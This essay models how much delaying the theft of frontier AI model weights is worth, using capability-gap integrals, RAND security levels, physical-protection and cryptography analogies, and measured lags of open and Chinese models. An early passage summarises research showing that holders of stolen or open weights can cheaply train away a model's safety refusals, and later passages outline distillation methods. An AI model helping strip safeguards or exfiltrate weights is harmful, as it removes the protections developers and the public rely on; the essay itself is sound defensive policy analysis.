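# How much is it worth to delay the theft of a frontier AI model?

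## What is stolen, and why the date of a theft matters

The theft of an AI model is the unauthorised copying of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. The thefts that matter most are of frontier models, which RAND (2024), an American policy-research organisation, defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time.

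When a thief copies a model, the developer keeps the original but loses exclusive use of it. Exclusive use becomes less valuable over time, because the developer will replace the model within months and the thief would eventually have reached the same capability by other means. A copy made in March is therefore worth more to a thief than a copy of the same file made in June. So a security measure that only delays the theft still reduces what the thief gains, and one can try to estimate by how much.

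### What a copy is good for

Weights are worth stealing because they condense most of the cost of making a model into one file. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and reproducing such weights would also take chips, training data and know-how. To use a stolen file, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), and the architecture, which is the model's structure before training. RAND regards the architecture as harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and adds that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

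Once the stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, the developer can no longer see what people do with it or ban them for misusing it. Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. According to CBS News, it could do so partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

The safeguards inside the model do not last long either. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released openly, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to remove a model's safeguards, and Qi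 and colleagues found that even further training on harmless data weakened them. Llama 2 is old and modest by present standards, so the dollar figure should not be applied to a frontier model, but a thief would have the same access to the weights that made these experiments possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats stolen weights as carrying the risks of openly released ones, possibly without the precautions that a developer might take before a release.

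A thief can also study the copy, adapt it with further training, or use its answers to train other models. But the copy won't receive the developer's later updates, and the file doesn't contain the methods used to produce it. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, therefore rates a developer's protection of its "algorithmic secrets" separately from its protection of weights. He thinks the secrets are harder to guard, because a month's most useful insights fit into about ten kilobytes of text, while frontier weights take up terabytes. A thief who has the weights but not the secrets has one good model and still has to find out how to make the next one.

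Chips are the one thing still in short supply. Half a cent per thousand tokens is cheap for a single user, but a government or company that wants the model to do the work of thousands of people has to get enough chips to run all that work at once.

### What is publicly known of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. This is slightly at odds with RAND's count, which by 2024 included one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably. The press reports behind that count concern leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither report concerns a break-in at a developer by a spy or a criminal group.

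Most of what has been added to the record since December 2025 is questions. In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and how that number had changed. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked whether the companies can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have a policy of telling the government when they detect a threat.

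Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, followed with letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, dated 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, writes that few cases of stolen weights are known and names none.

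The nearest thing to a newer case came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) mentions datasets and other AI-related data in a second breach later that month. Inc. Russia reports, second-hand, that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised material. Even if that is right, Fireworks gives developers access to open models and does not build frontier ones, and none of the three accounts mentions a frontier developer's weights.

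This record is probably too thin to offer much comfort. A thief who has a frontier model gains by keeping quiet, and a developer who has lost one may not know or may prefer not to say. Members of Congress have asked for a list of attempts, which suggests that the companies don't publish one. Expert opinion is gloomier than the record. Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who go to such workshops are probably more worried than most, so the polls are weak evidence too.

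### Security levels with a clock in them

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND, which sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and matched each class with a security level. A developer reaches a level when it can reliably hold off attackers in the matching class. Dean summarises the classes as follows.

| Security level | Attacker | Budget | Length of the operation |
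|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and hobbyists | up to $1,000 | several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | up to $10,000 | several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | up to $1 million | several months |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | up to $10 million | about a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | up to $1 billion | several years |

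Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weight security at the end of 2024, assuming that about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. He thought Google might be at level 3. He also expected that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about twelve months, even as a top-priority government effort. These are an outsider's estimates and nearly two years old, so they are weak evidence of where the companies stand now, but they may help explain why few people expect protection against the strongest states soon.

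The last column already accounts for time through the attacker's patience. Dean also specifies how long the defender must hold out. By his definition, a developer has weights security at a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding that level's attacker when the attacker tries to steal frontier weights in under two months. In an online discussion of "state-proof" security, one participant chose a longer period, saying that a top-priority Chinese effort should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Another replied that no realistic set of measures could protect a file in constant use for that long.

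The two-year standard is much stricter than the two-month one. If the chance of a theft is the same in every two-month period, a 95 per cent chance of holding out for two months shrinks to about 74 per cent over a year and 54 per cent over two years. To meet the two-year standard, a developer would need a 98 to 99 per cent chance of holding out in each two-month period. Assuming a constant chance is crude, since a long operation may spend its first year gaining access and succeed only afterwards. Still, a developer that only just met Dean's definition of level 5 would face close to even odds of losing a model to a determined state within two years.

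Some defences work by slowing the theft down. Dean considers a thief who has to move about two terabytes out of a data centre in a month. That works out to roughly six megabits a second, less than an ordinary home connection carries. If the developer could limit the thief to a tenth of that rate, the copying would take ten months. By then the developer would probably have a better model and the thief's copy would be outdated.

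### What one more month is worth

Developers can make theft by the strongest attackers slower and less likely, but they cannot currently rule it out. If that is right, it makes sense to ask what one more month without a theft is worth.

The value of delay depends partly on who the thief is. In letters quoted by Alper, Khanna warned that a hostile non-state group with an advanced model might endanger all of humanity, and that China might wipe out the American lead. If China is the thief, a later theft preserves that lead for longer. If the thief is a group bent on destruction, the danger depends on what the model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models, and the stolen file is about as dangerous in June as it was in March. Delaying the theft from March to June then helps mainly by giving everyone else three more months to prepare, perhaps with a better model. A calculation based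 on the capability gap therefore fits theft by China well, but fits theft by a destructive group only loosely.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, provides a scale for measuring the gap by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the frontier, meaning the capability of the best model at a given date, has risen about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Most of the other quantities are lengths of time. The table gives each of them a letter and a value in a standard example, whose round numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

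| Quantity | Meaning | Standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation spacing (T) | Months between one new generation of the developer's model and the next | 3 months |
| Step size (Δ) | Capability that one generation adds | 3.6 ECI points |
| Theft delay (D) | Months from the moment the weights exist to the moment the thief copies them | 1 month |
| Absorption time (A) | Months from copying the weights to using the model at useful scale | 1 month |
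| Own lag (M) | Months by which the thief would trail without stealing weights | 6 months |
| Recurrence probability (p) | Chance that the thief steals any given generation | no fixed value |
| Stakes weight (w) | How much one unit of capability gap matters at a given date | constant |

Suppose the developer finishes a model on 1 January. The thief copies it on 1 February and has it working at useful scale on 1 March. The thief's lag (L) is two months: one of delay before the theft and one of absorption after it. On 1 April the developer finishes the next generation, which is 3.6 points better, so the thief has been level with the frontier for one month. If the theft happens on 1 March instead, the thief is ready on 1 April, just as the developer finishes the next generation, and never draws level.

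Without theft, the thief would have reached the January model's capability on 1 July. Stealing on 1 February therefore brings that capability forward by four months, and stealing on 1 March by three. The six months of own lag are the time the thief would need to catch up through its own research, open models, and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese firms of distillation, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If either is right, distillation is an important route. The faster these other routes are, the less a theft adds, and the less there is to gain by delaying it.

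Capability gaps differ in both size and length, so the unit has to combine the two. A point-month is a gap of one point lasting one month, and a lead of 3.6 points that lasts one month comes to 3.6 point-months. With a constant stakes weight, each point-month counts the same whenever it falls. This is a convenient starting assumption, but it is unrealistic if a lead matters more in some years than in others.

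All of this concerns a single theft. A thief who got in once may get in again, or may still be inside when the developer finishes the April model. In that case, the month of delay gained in January has to be gained again for each new generation of model. There is no standard estimate of the probability of a repeat theft because there is almost no public evidence to base one on.

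## The value of delay as an area between two capability curves

The simplest way to value a delay is to measure the area between two curves of the thief's capability over time, one for an early theft and one for a late theft. The curves are the same until the early copy works. The early thief then jumps to the level of the stolen model, while the late thief continues with what it already has. The curves meet again once the late copy works. The area between them is the capability the thief lost over that period because of the delay.

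In symbols, the value of a delay is

V = ∫ w(t) · [C₁(t) − C₂(t)] dt

where C₁(t) is the thief's capability at date t after an early theft, C₂(t) is its capability at the same date after a late theft, and w(t) is the stakes weight. If w is always 1, with capability in ECI points and time in months, V comes out in point-months. The weight need not be constant: in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development, a month's pause saves the most risk at the start of a rapid takeoff and adds risk if it begins after about month 16.

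Some people will care less about what the thief can do than about how far ahead the developer stays. The same integral serves them too. Let F(t) be the frontier at date t, and suppose that the developer's best model sets it. The developer's lead is F(t) − C₁(t) after an early theft and F(t) − C₂(t) after a late one. The late theft leaves the larger lead, by

[F(t) − C₂(t)] − [F(t) − C₁(t)] = C₁(t) − C₂(t).

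F(t) cancels, so the extra lead the developer keeps equals the capability the thief goes without. This holds only if the developer follows the same path in both cases. If the measures that delay the theft also slow the developer's research, the equation contains two different frontiers, which don't cancel.

The lead in this calculation is a difference in capability, which is easy to confuse with a lead in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two rival powers that agree to pause AI development, distinguishes three measures. The capability gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower at one date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped. In the paper's main scenario, the calendar lag is six months but the catch-up time is twelve.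 The own lag M in the standard example is a calendar lag, which the integral converts into a capability gap before summing.

### One theft, month by month

In the standard example, a thief that steals nothing trails the developer by six months. From January to March, its model is therefore equivalent to the one the developer finished the previous July, which is two steps of 3.6 points each below the January model. From April to June it is one step below, and on 1 July it reaches the January model's level, which the table sets at zero.

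| Period | Developer | Thief without a theft | Thief whose copy works from 1 March | Thief whose copy works from 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 0 | −7.2 | −7.2 | −7.2 |
| March | 0 | −7.2 | 0 | −7.2 |
| April to June | +3.6 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| July to September | +7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A thief whose copy works from 1 March gains 7.2 points for one month, 3.6 points for the next three months, and nothing from July onward, for a total of 7.2 + 10.8 = 18 point-months.

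Counting the developer's lead gives the same total. Without a theft, the developer leads by 7.2 points in every month from March to June, which adds up to 28.8 point-months. With the theft, it has no lead in March and leads by 3.6 points from April to June, which adds up to 10.8 point-months, so it loses 18 point-months of lead.

Now delay the theft by a month at a time, with one month of absorption in every case.

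| Date of the copy | Copy works from | Worth of the theft (point-months) | Removed by the latest month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 1 March | 18 | |
| 1 March | 1 April | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 April | 1 May | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 May | 1 June | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 June | 1 July | 0 | 3.6 |

The first extra month is worth twice as much as any of the next three, and a fifth would be worth nothing. There is a simple reason for this pattern. The early and late thieves differ only between the date s₁, when the early copy starts to work, and the date s₂, when the late one does. If the weights come into existence at date 0, and s₂ is no later than M, the integral shrinks to

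V = ∫ w(t) · [F(0) − F(t − M)] dt, taken from s₁ to s₂.

F(0) is the capability of the stolen model, and F(t − M) is the capability the thief has without it. One more day of delay is therefore worth the gap between the two on that day, which is two steps in March and one step from April. The value of delay depends on how much better the stolen model is than the thief's own on the day the copy would have started to work, and the length of the delay matters only through that difference.

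This also means that a reliable delay is better than an unreliable one with the same average. Suppose that under a security measure the thief is equally likely to copy the model on 1 February, as it would have without the measure, or on 1 June. The average delay is two months, and the measure saves 9 point-months on average. A measure that delayed the theft by two months for certain would save 10.8. The unreliable measure saves less because it leaves March exposed half the time, and the longer delay it provides the other half of the time extends into later months, when delay is worth less.

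These numbers depend on the thief's own lag being six months. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post on the motives for weight theft, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would fetch much if open models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. The arithmetic supports this. If M were two months, the thief would reach the January model's level without stealing on 1 March, the same day its stolen copy started to work, so the theft would be worth nothing. The table also assumes that the thief takes only the January model.

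### A published relative

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses an integral of the same kind to ask whether a developer should publish a model's weights. In his model an adversary obtains an adequate substitute for the unpublished model at some random date. The substitute may come from theft, distillation, the adversary's own research or another company's release, and the date is that of whichever arrives first. If the chance of success stays constant at a rate of λ a year, and a year of access counts for less the later it falls, at a discount rate ρ, the adversary can expect

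λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

discounted years of access. The discounting amounts to a stakes weight of w(t) = e^(−ρt), which falls steadily.

Commey's model resembles the calculation above in two ways. The adversary has the capability from the earliest of several dates, just as the thief in the standard example has it from D + A or from M, whichever comes first. The model also includes a lag between obtaining weights and using them effectively, which is the absorption time A. But once the adversary has a substitute, its advantage never becomes outdated. Apart from discounting, a month's delay deprives the adversary of a month of access, whenever the delay occurs. This seems wrong for the theft of a frontier model, since both the thief and the developer keep improving.

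He worries mainly that withholding a model can hurt defenders more than adversaries. In his baseline, which he does not present as an estimate, capable adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and defenders wait 1.43 years. Better protection against theft mostly avoids this problem because it delays thieves without taking the model away from defenders who already have lawful access.

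### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 18 point-months depends on five simplifying assumptions, some weaker than others: capability can be measured on one scale, the clock starts when the weights exist, the theft does not change the thief's other progress, the stakes add up over time, and the developer does not slow down.

A single capability scale is convenient because the ECI already provides one, but a thief may want a model for only one skill. Commey points out that a substitute may be good enough for finding software flaws but not for an autonomous break-in. If a thief interested only in hacking had models that were six months behind on the ECI but nine months behind at breaking into networks, the thief would gain more than the table shows, and for longer.

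Adding up points also assumes that every point does equal harm. Commey allows harm to rise faster than the gap. If harm rose with the square of the thief's gain, the first extra month of delay in the standard example would remove 57 per cent of the harm from the theft, compared with 40 per cent if every point counted equally. Counting every point equally therefore probably understates how much the earliest months of delay matter.

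The estimated value of a theft depends heavily on the date from which the delay is measured. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and Banerjee thinks there is decent value in stealing one at that stage, particularly if it speeds up AI research. Suppose the developer in the example released its January model on 1 March, and the thief copied it that day. Measured from 1 January, the delay is two months and the theft is worth 10.8 point-months. Someone who measured from the release would record no delay and value the theft at 25.2 point-months, as if the thief had copied the model on 1 January. The true starting date is slightly uncertain, because developers save intermediate versions during training and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model.

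The premise that the theft doesn't affect the thief's other progress is much harder to defend. In the table, the stolen model is only a tool that the thief uses until its own work overtakes it. But a thief might cut back its own research once it had a better model for free, or it might use the copy to do research faster. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, which would help a lagging country leap ahead.

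Gan's model shows what could happen between these extremes. His follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, 10.6 per cent in his calibration. A thief that had jumped ahead by stealing would have less left to learn from the leader, so its advantage over its own no-theft path would shrink gradually. If the thief's own research stayed steady, a gain of 7.2 points in March would fall to about 4.7 points by July at Gan's rate, rather than to zero as in the standard example.

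The two differ because Gan's follower would build on the stolen capability, whereas the thief in the standard example only runs the copy. Gan fitted his rate to a scenario of very fast AI progress, so the 4.7 should not be taken too seriously. Still, it suggests that 18 point-months may be too low for a thief with a capable research programme.

The premise that stakes add up over time fits some harms better than others. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. A point-month roughly measures the danger of use, but it is a poor measure of harms that happen once, such as an attack by a destructive group. Commey puts such harms outside his integral, as a one-time loss that arises because nobody can recall copied weights.

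The area is also a poor measure if what matters is who reaches some decisive level first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still arrives first at AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In point-months, the follower's time in front counts as a serious loss for the leader, even though it didn't change who arrived first. The area is a sensible measure only if a temporary advantage is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it before the other side caught up.

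Finally, the developer must keep to its schedule. Suppose the measures that push the theft from February to March also make the developer's April model a week late. During that week, the developer has no lead over the thief, whose copy has just started to work. If the model had been on time, the developer would have led by 3.6 points, so it loses a quarter of a month at 3.6 points, or 0.9 point-months. The thief still misses 7.2 point-months, but the developer's lead grows by only 6.3.

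A slower developer could also slow the thief, because the thief learns from what the developer does. Gan's follower needs twelve months to catch a stationary leader because diffusion fades as the gap closes. The thief's own lag M therefore depends on the developer's pace, and would probably lengthen if the developer slowed down a lot. An early theft may also slow the developer. Banerjee expects a robbed company to tighten its security heavily, and if that hampered its researchers, delaying the theft would also give the developer some months of faster work.

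### Delay that waits for the guards

People who protect nuclear material have valued delay for decades, but by a different standard. A lock or a wall gives the guards time to arrive. *Access Delay*, a chapter in a textbook on physical protection, explains that sites need such barriers because they can rarely post guards beside everything worth protecting. A barrier succeeds if the guards arrive before the intruder finishes and fails otherwise.

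According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), delay is effective only after detection, and detection and response together must take less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. Aragon's *Physical Protection System Design* (2013) calls this the principle of timely detection. It also defines the critical detection point as the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond.

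Suppose the guards take five minutes to respond, and an intruder needs three minutes to cross a yard, four to break a door and two to open a cage. An alarm at the start of the yard leaves nine minutes and an alarm at the door leaves six, so either is early enough. An alarm at the cage leaves only two, so the door is the critical detection point. If the only sensor is at the door, adding a fence in front of it that takes ten minutes to cross gives the guards no extra time. If the only sensor is at the cage, the cage has to hold for more than five minutes for the guards to arrive in time.

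Guards can arrive too late because the alarm was late, the barriers were weak or the guards were slow, and Aragon treats each as a separate failure. In practice none of these times is certain, so Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, combined detection, communication, delay and response times into one probability that the response interrupts the intruder in time. The method was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. "Delay after detection" is still the first principle for barriers in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), training material on protecting research reactors.

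For weights, the equivalent of the guards is a security team that notices the copying and cuts the connection. The team has to act before the copying ends, because nobody can retrieve a file that has already left. The month of absorption that follows doesn't help the team, but it counts fully in the area calculation.

### Secrets that only have to last

Cryptographers ask how long information must stay secret. Tiltman, a career British codebreaker, observed in *Some Principles of Cryptographic Security* that ciphers used in the field often don't need long-term security, because the information is of no use to an enemy after some minimum time. For example, a cipher protecting an order to attack at dawn is good enough if the enemy doesn't break it until noon.

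Other secrets have to be kept for much longer. Cover time is how long encryption has to keep a message secret. Anderson (1997), in *Cover time*, put it at about 70 years, a human lifespan, for the medical records of a politician treated for venereal disease as a teenager. He assumed that computing capability doubles every eighteen months, so each extra bit in a key adds eighteen months of protection. He also allowed that governments might already be able to find 64-bit keys. Seventy years is about 47 doublings, and adding 47 bits to 64 gives 111, close to the lower end of the 112 to 128 bits he recommended.

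Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, applied the same thinking to quantum computers that will break much of today's encryption. He argued that systems promising long-term confidentiality have to switch to new encryption sooner than the rest. In Mosca's inequality, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to switch, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. For example, a hospital that needs ten years of secrecy and five years to change its systems will have some records exposed too early if such a computer arrives in less than fifteen years.

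The secret-lifetime rule and the area calculation both account for the fact that a secret loses value over time, but the rule has only two outcomes, success and failure. In the standard example, the January model stops being useful to the thief on 1 July, so a copy made on or after 1 June comes too late to matter. Under the rule, protection succeeds if it holds until June, and failing in May is as bad as failing in February.

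### How many months should the developer buy?

The three approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a thief starts copying the January weights on 1 January and would finish on 1 February. The developer can slow the copying by limiting outgoing traffic, but loses the equivalent of 5 point-months for each extra month it takes. An alarm goes off on the first day, and the security team needs ten weeks, until 12 March, to find and close the thief's route out.

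| Extra delay | Cost (point-months) | Saved if the response fails | Saved if the response works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 months | 10 | 10.8 | 18 |
| 3 months | 15 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 4 months | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Judged by the area alone, the developer should buy one month of delay, which saves 7.2 and costs 5. A second month also costs 5 but saves only 3.6. Under the rule for guards, the developer should buy two months, because with only one the thief finishes copying on 1 March, eleven days before the team is ready. With two, the copying lasts until 1 April. Under the secret-lifetime rule, it should buy four months, which cost 20 and save 18, so that the copy is useless by the time it works on 1 July.

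The choice between one and two months of delay depends on the alarm. If the response works with probability q, two months save 10.8 + 7.2q on average, which leaves 0.8 + 7.2q after the cost. One month leaves 2.2. Two months are therefore better when q is above about 0.19, so an alarm that leads to a timely response only one time in four would justify the second month. Without a working alarm, or with a team that needs half a year, the extra months only make the copy older, and the developer should stop at one.

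## What the thief would have had without stealing

A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the capability the thief could get in other ways. The lag M that the thief would have without stealing therefore caps the value of any delay. Once the thief's lag L reaches M, the developer gains nothing by delaying the theft another month.

A developer can lengthen L with better security but has much less influence over M. The table varies M and keeps everything else the same as in the standard example.

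| Own lag (M) | Worth of the theft (point-months) | Removed by one extra month of delay | Extra delay that makes the copy worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 month |
| 4 months | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2 months |
| 6 months | 18 | 7.2 | 4 months |
| 8 months | 32.4 | 7.2 | 6 months |
| 13 months | 93.6 | 14.4 | 11 months |

The value of the theft rises much faster than the thief's lag, M, because a thief that is further behind gets a bigger jump in capability and keeps it for longer. Doubling M from four months to eight makes the theft 4.5 times as valuable. A modest error in estimating M can therefore cause a large error in the estimated value of delay.

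### Measured lags

For a thief with no research of its own, the best substitute is an open model, whose maker has published the weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's figure in October 2025 was three months (Edwards and Emberson 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

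The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, but only on cyber tasks, so its evidence is narrower than Epoch's. According to Commey, AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models perform about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. AISI considers its longer tasks, which used only a handful of simulated networks, weaker evidence than its set of 70 shorter ones.

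A Chinese state agency could probably use China's best models, open or not. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that covers AI, says these are six and a half months behind the best American models across dozens of tests. It doesn't name a source for this, but Epoch AI gives a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre estimated in April that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

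Epoch puts open models four months behind and Chinese models seven months behind, even though Chinese companies make many of the best open models. The figures probably differ because the first covers only 2026, while the second is an average going back to 2023.

### Why a published lag is only a rough guide to M

Progress is visible only when someone releases a model, and two models rarely have the same score. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a measured lag can therefore be too long or too short, depending on how one defines it.

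Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was almost eight and a half months behind if we count from GPT-5, which it beat, or five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro, which it didn't reach. Kimi's score is also uncertain. Epoch's range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days after Kimi.

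Epoch AI's average gap has a similar problem. Epoch puts the gap at four months, or 8 points, but at the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the frontier, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The mismatch may come from different ways of counting, but it suggests that four months is towards the low end. The standard example, in which a thief six months behind starts 7.2 points down, is closer to Epoch's gap in points than to its gap in months.

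These are also backward-looking calendar lags, but the value of a theft depends on how long the thief would need to match the model without stealing it. scaling01 calls estimating this forward-looking gap a forecasting exercise, because it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up research. The two gaps are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady pace.

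Published lags can understate M because they compare one release with another, while a thief can copy a model that the developer is still using only internally. Suppose the developer in the standard example used its January model only internally for two months before releasing it, and the thief would have matched it six months after the release. Then M would be eight months, and the theft would be worth 32.4 point-months instead of 18.

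The thief may also have good models it hasn't released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China quite possibly has private models that are "really, really good". A speaker quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* thinks the gap may be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models. Outsiders can't easily tell which side is holding back more.

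### Distillation is already in the lag

The published lags reflect what followers achieved with every route they had, including distillation. Starting from a lag of six months and then subtracting time for distillation would therefore count distillation twice.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, describes several ways a company can distill a stronger model. The company can get that model to write new training data, reveal its reasoning step by step, clean up existing data, or grade a weaker model's attempts at hard problems.

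Distillation can start very soon after a release. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But unlike a thief, a distiller has to wait until it can send the model questions. This is another reason stealing an unreleased model adds more than stealing a released one.

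In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its training cost leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI.

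80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Together, these estimates would put China about 6.5 months behind.

If they are right, a developer that stopped distillation completely would raise M from 6.5 months to 13. In the standard example, that would raise the value of a weight theft from 21.6 point-months to 93.6, and the value of the first extra month of delay from 7.2 to 14.4. Success against distillation would therefore make weight theft more attractive and protection against it more valuable. A country that blocked only one route might mainly cause the thief to switch to the other.

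The close fit probably shouldn't inspire much confidence. CNAS says that measuring the effect directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because they distilled those skills or because their makers concentrated on useful work. Anthropic, which has been a victim of distillation and favours tighter export controls, also attributes Chinese companies' progress to their talent and their use of loopholes in those controls. Some of the missing 6.5 months may therefore have nothing to do with distillation.

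CNAS's main argument that distillation works is that competitive companies wouldn't keep paying for it if it were useless. It also points to the volume of data extracted. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together extracted 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's models. Divided equally, that is at least 50 billion each, about eight times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how many months it saves.

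People also disagree about how well distilled models perform. In April 2026 the White House said that they don't match the full performance of the originals, although they may appear to on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always is, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. If the White House is right, a lag measured on benchmarks understates M, because a thief with a distilled model would still gain something by stealing the original.

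### Is the lag getting shorter?

The most dramatic claims that China is catching up are based on models' scores. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent and described it as largely closed. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

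Epoch's 8 points are only about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score, but they equal nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

The best evidence for a shorter lag is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis and trailed only two newer American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. GPT-5.5 had come out twelve weeks earlier, so by this count Kimi K3 was less than three months behind. With M at three months, the theft in the standard example would be worth only 3.6 point-months.

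However, this short lag is for one model in one ranking. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained the model on Fable 5's answers, the lag may stay short only as long as Moonshot can get such answers.

Other forecasters expect little change. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is three to six months behind and thinks the gap is on track to stay the same size, partly because Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on chips. The lag AISI measures on cyber tasks has shortened, but the lag Epoch measures for open models has grown by a month.

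Six months still seems a reasonable round figure for a Chinese state thief, but anything from three to eight months is defensible. Over that range, the theft's value varies ninefold, from 3.6 to 32.4 point-months.

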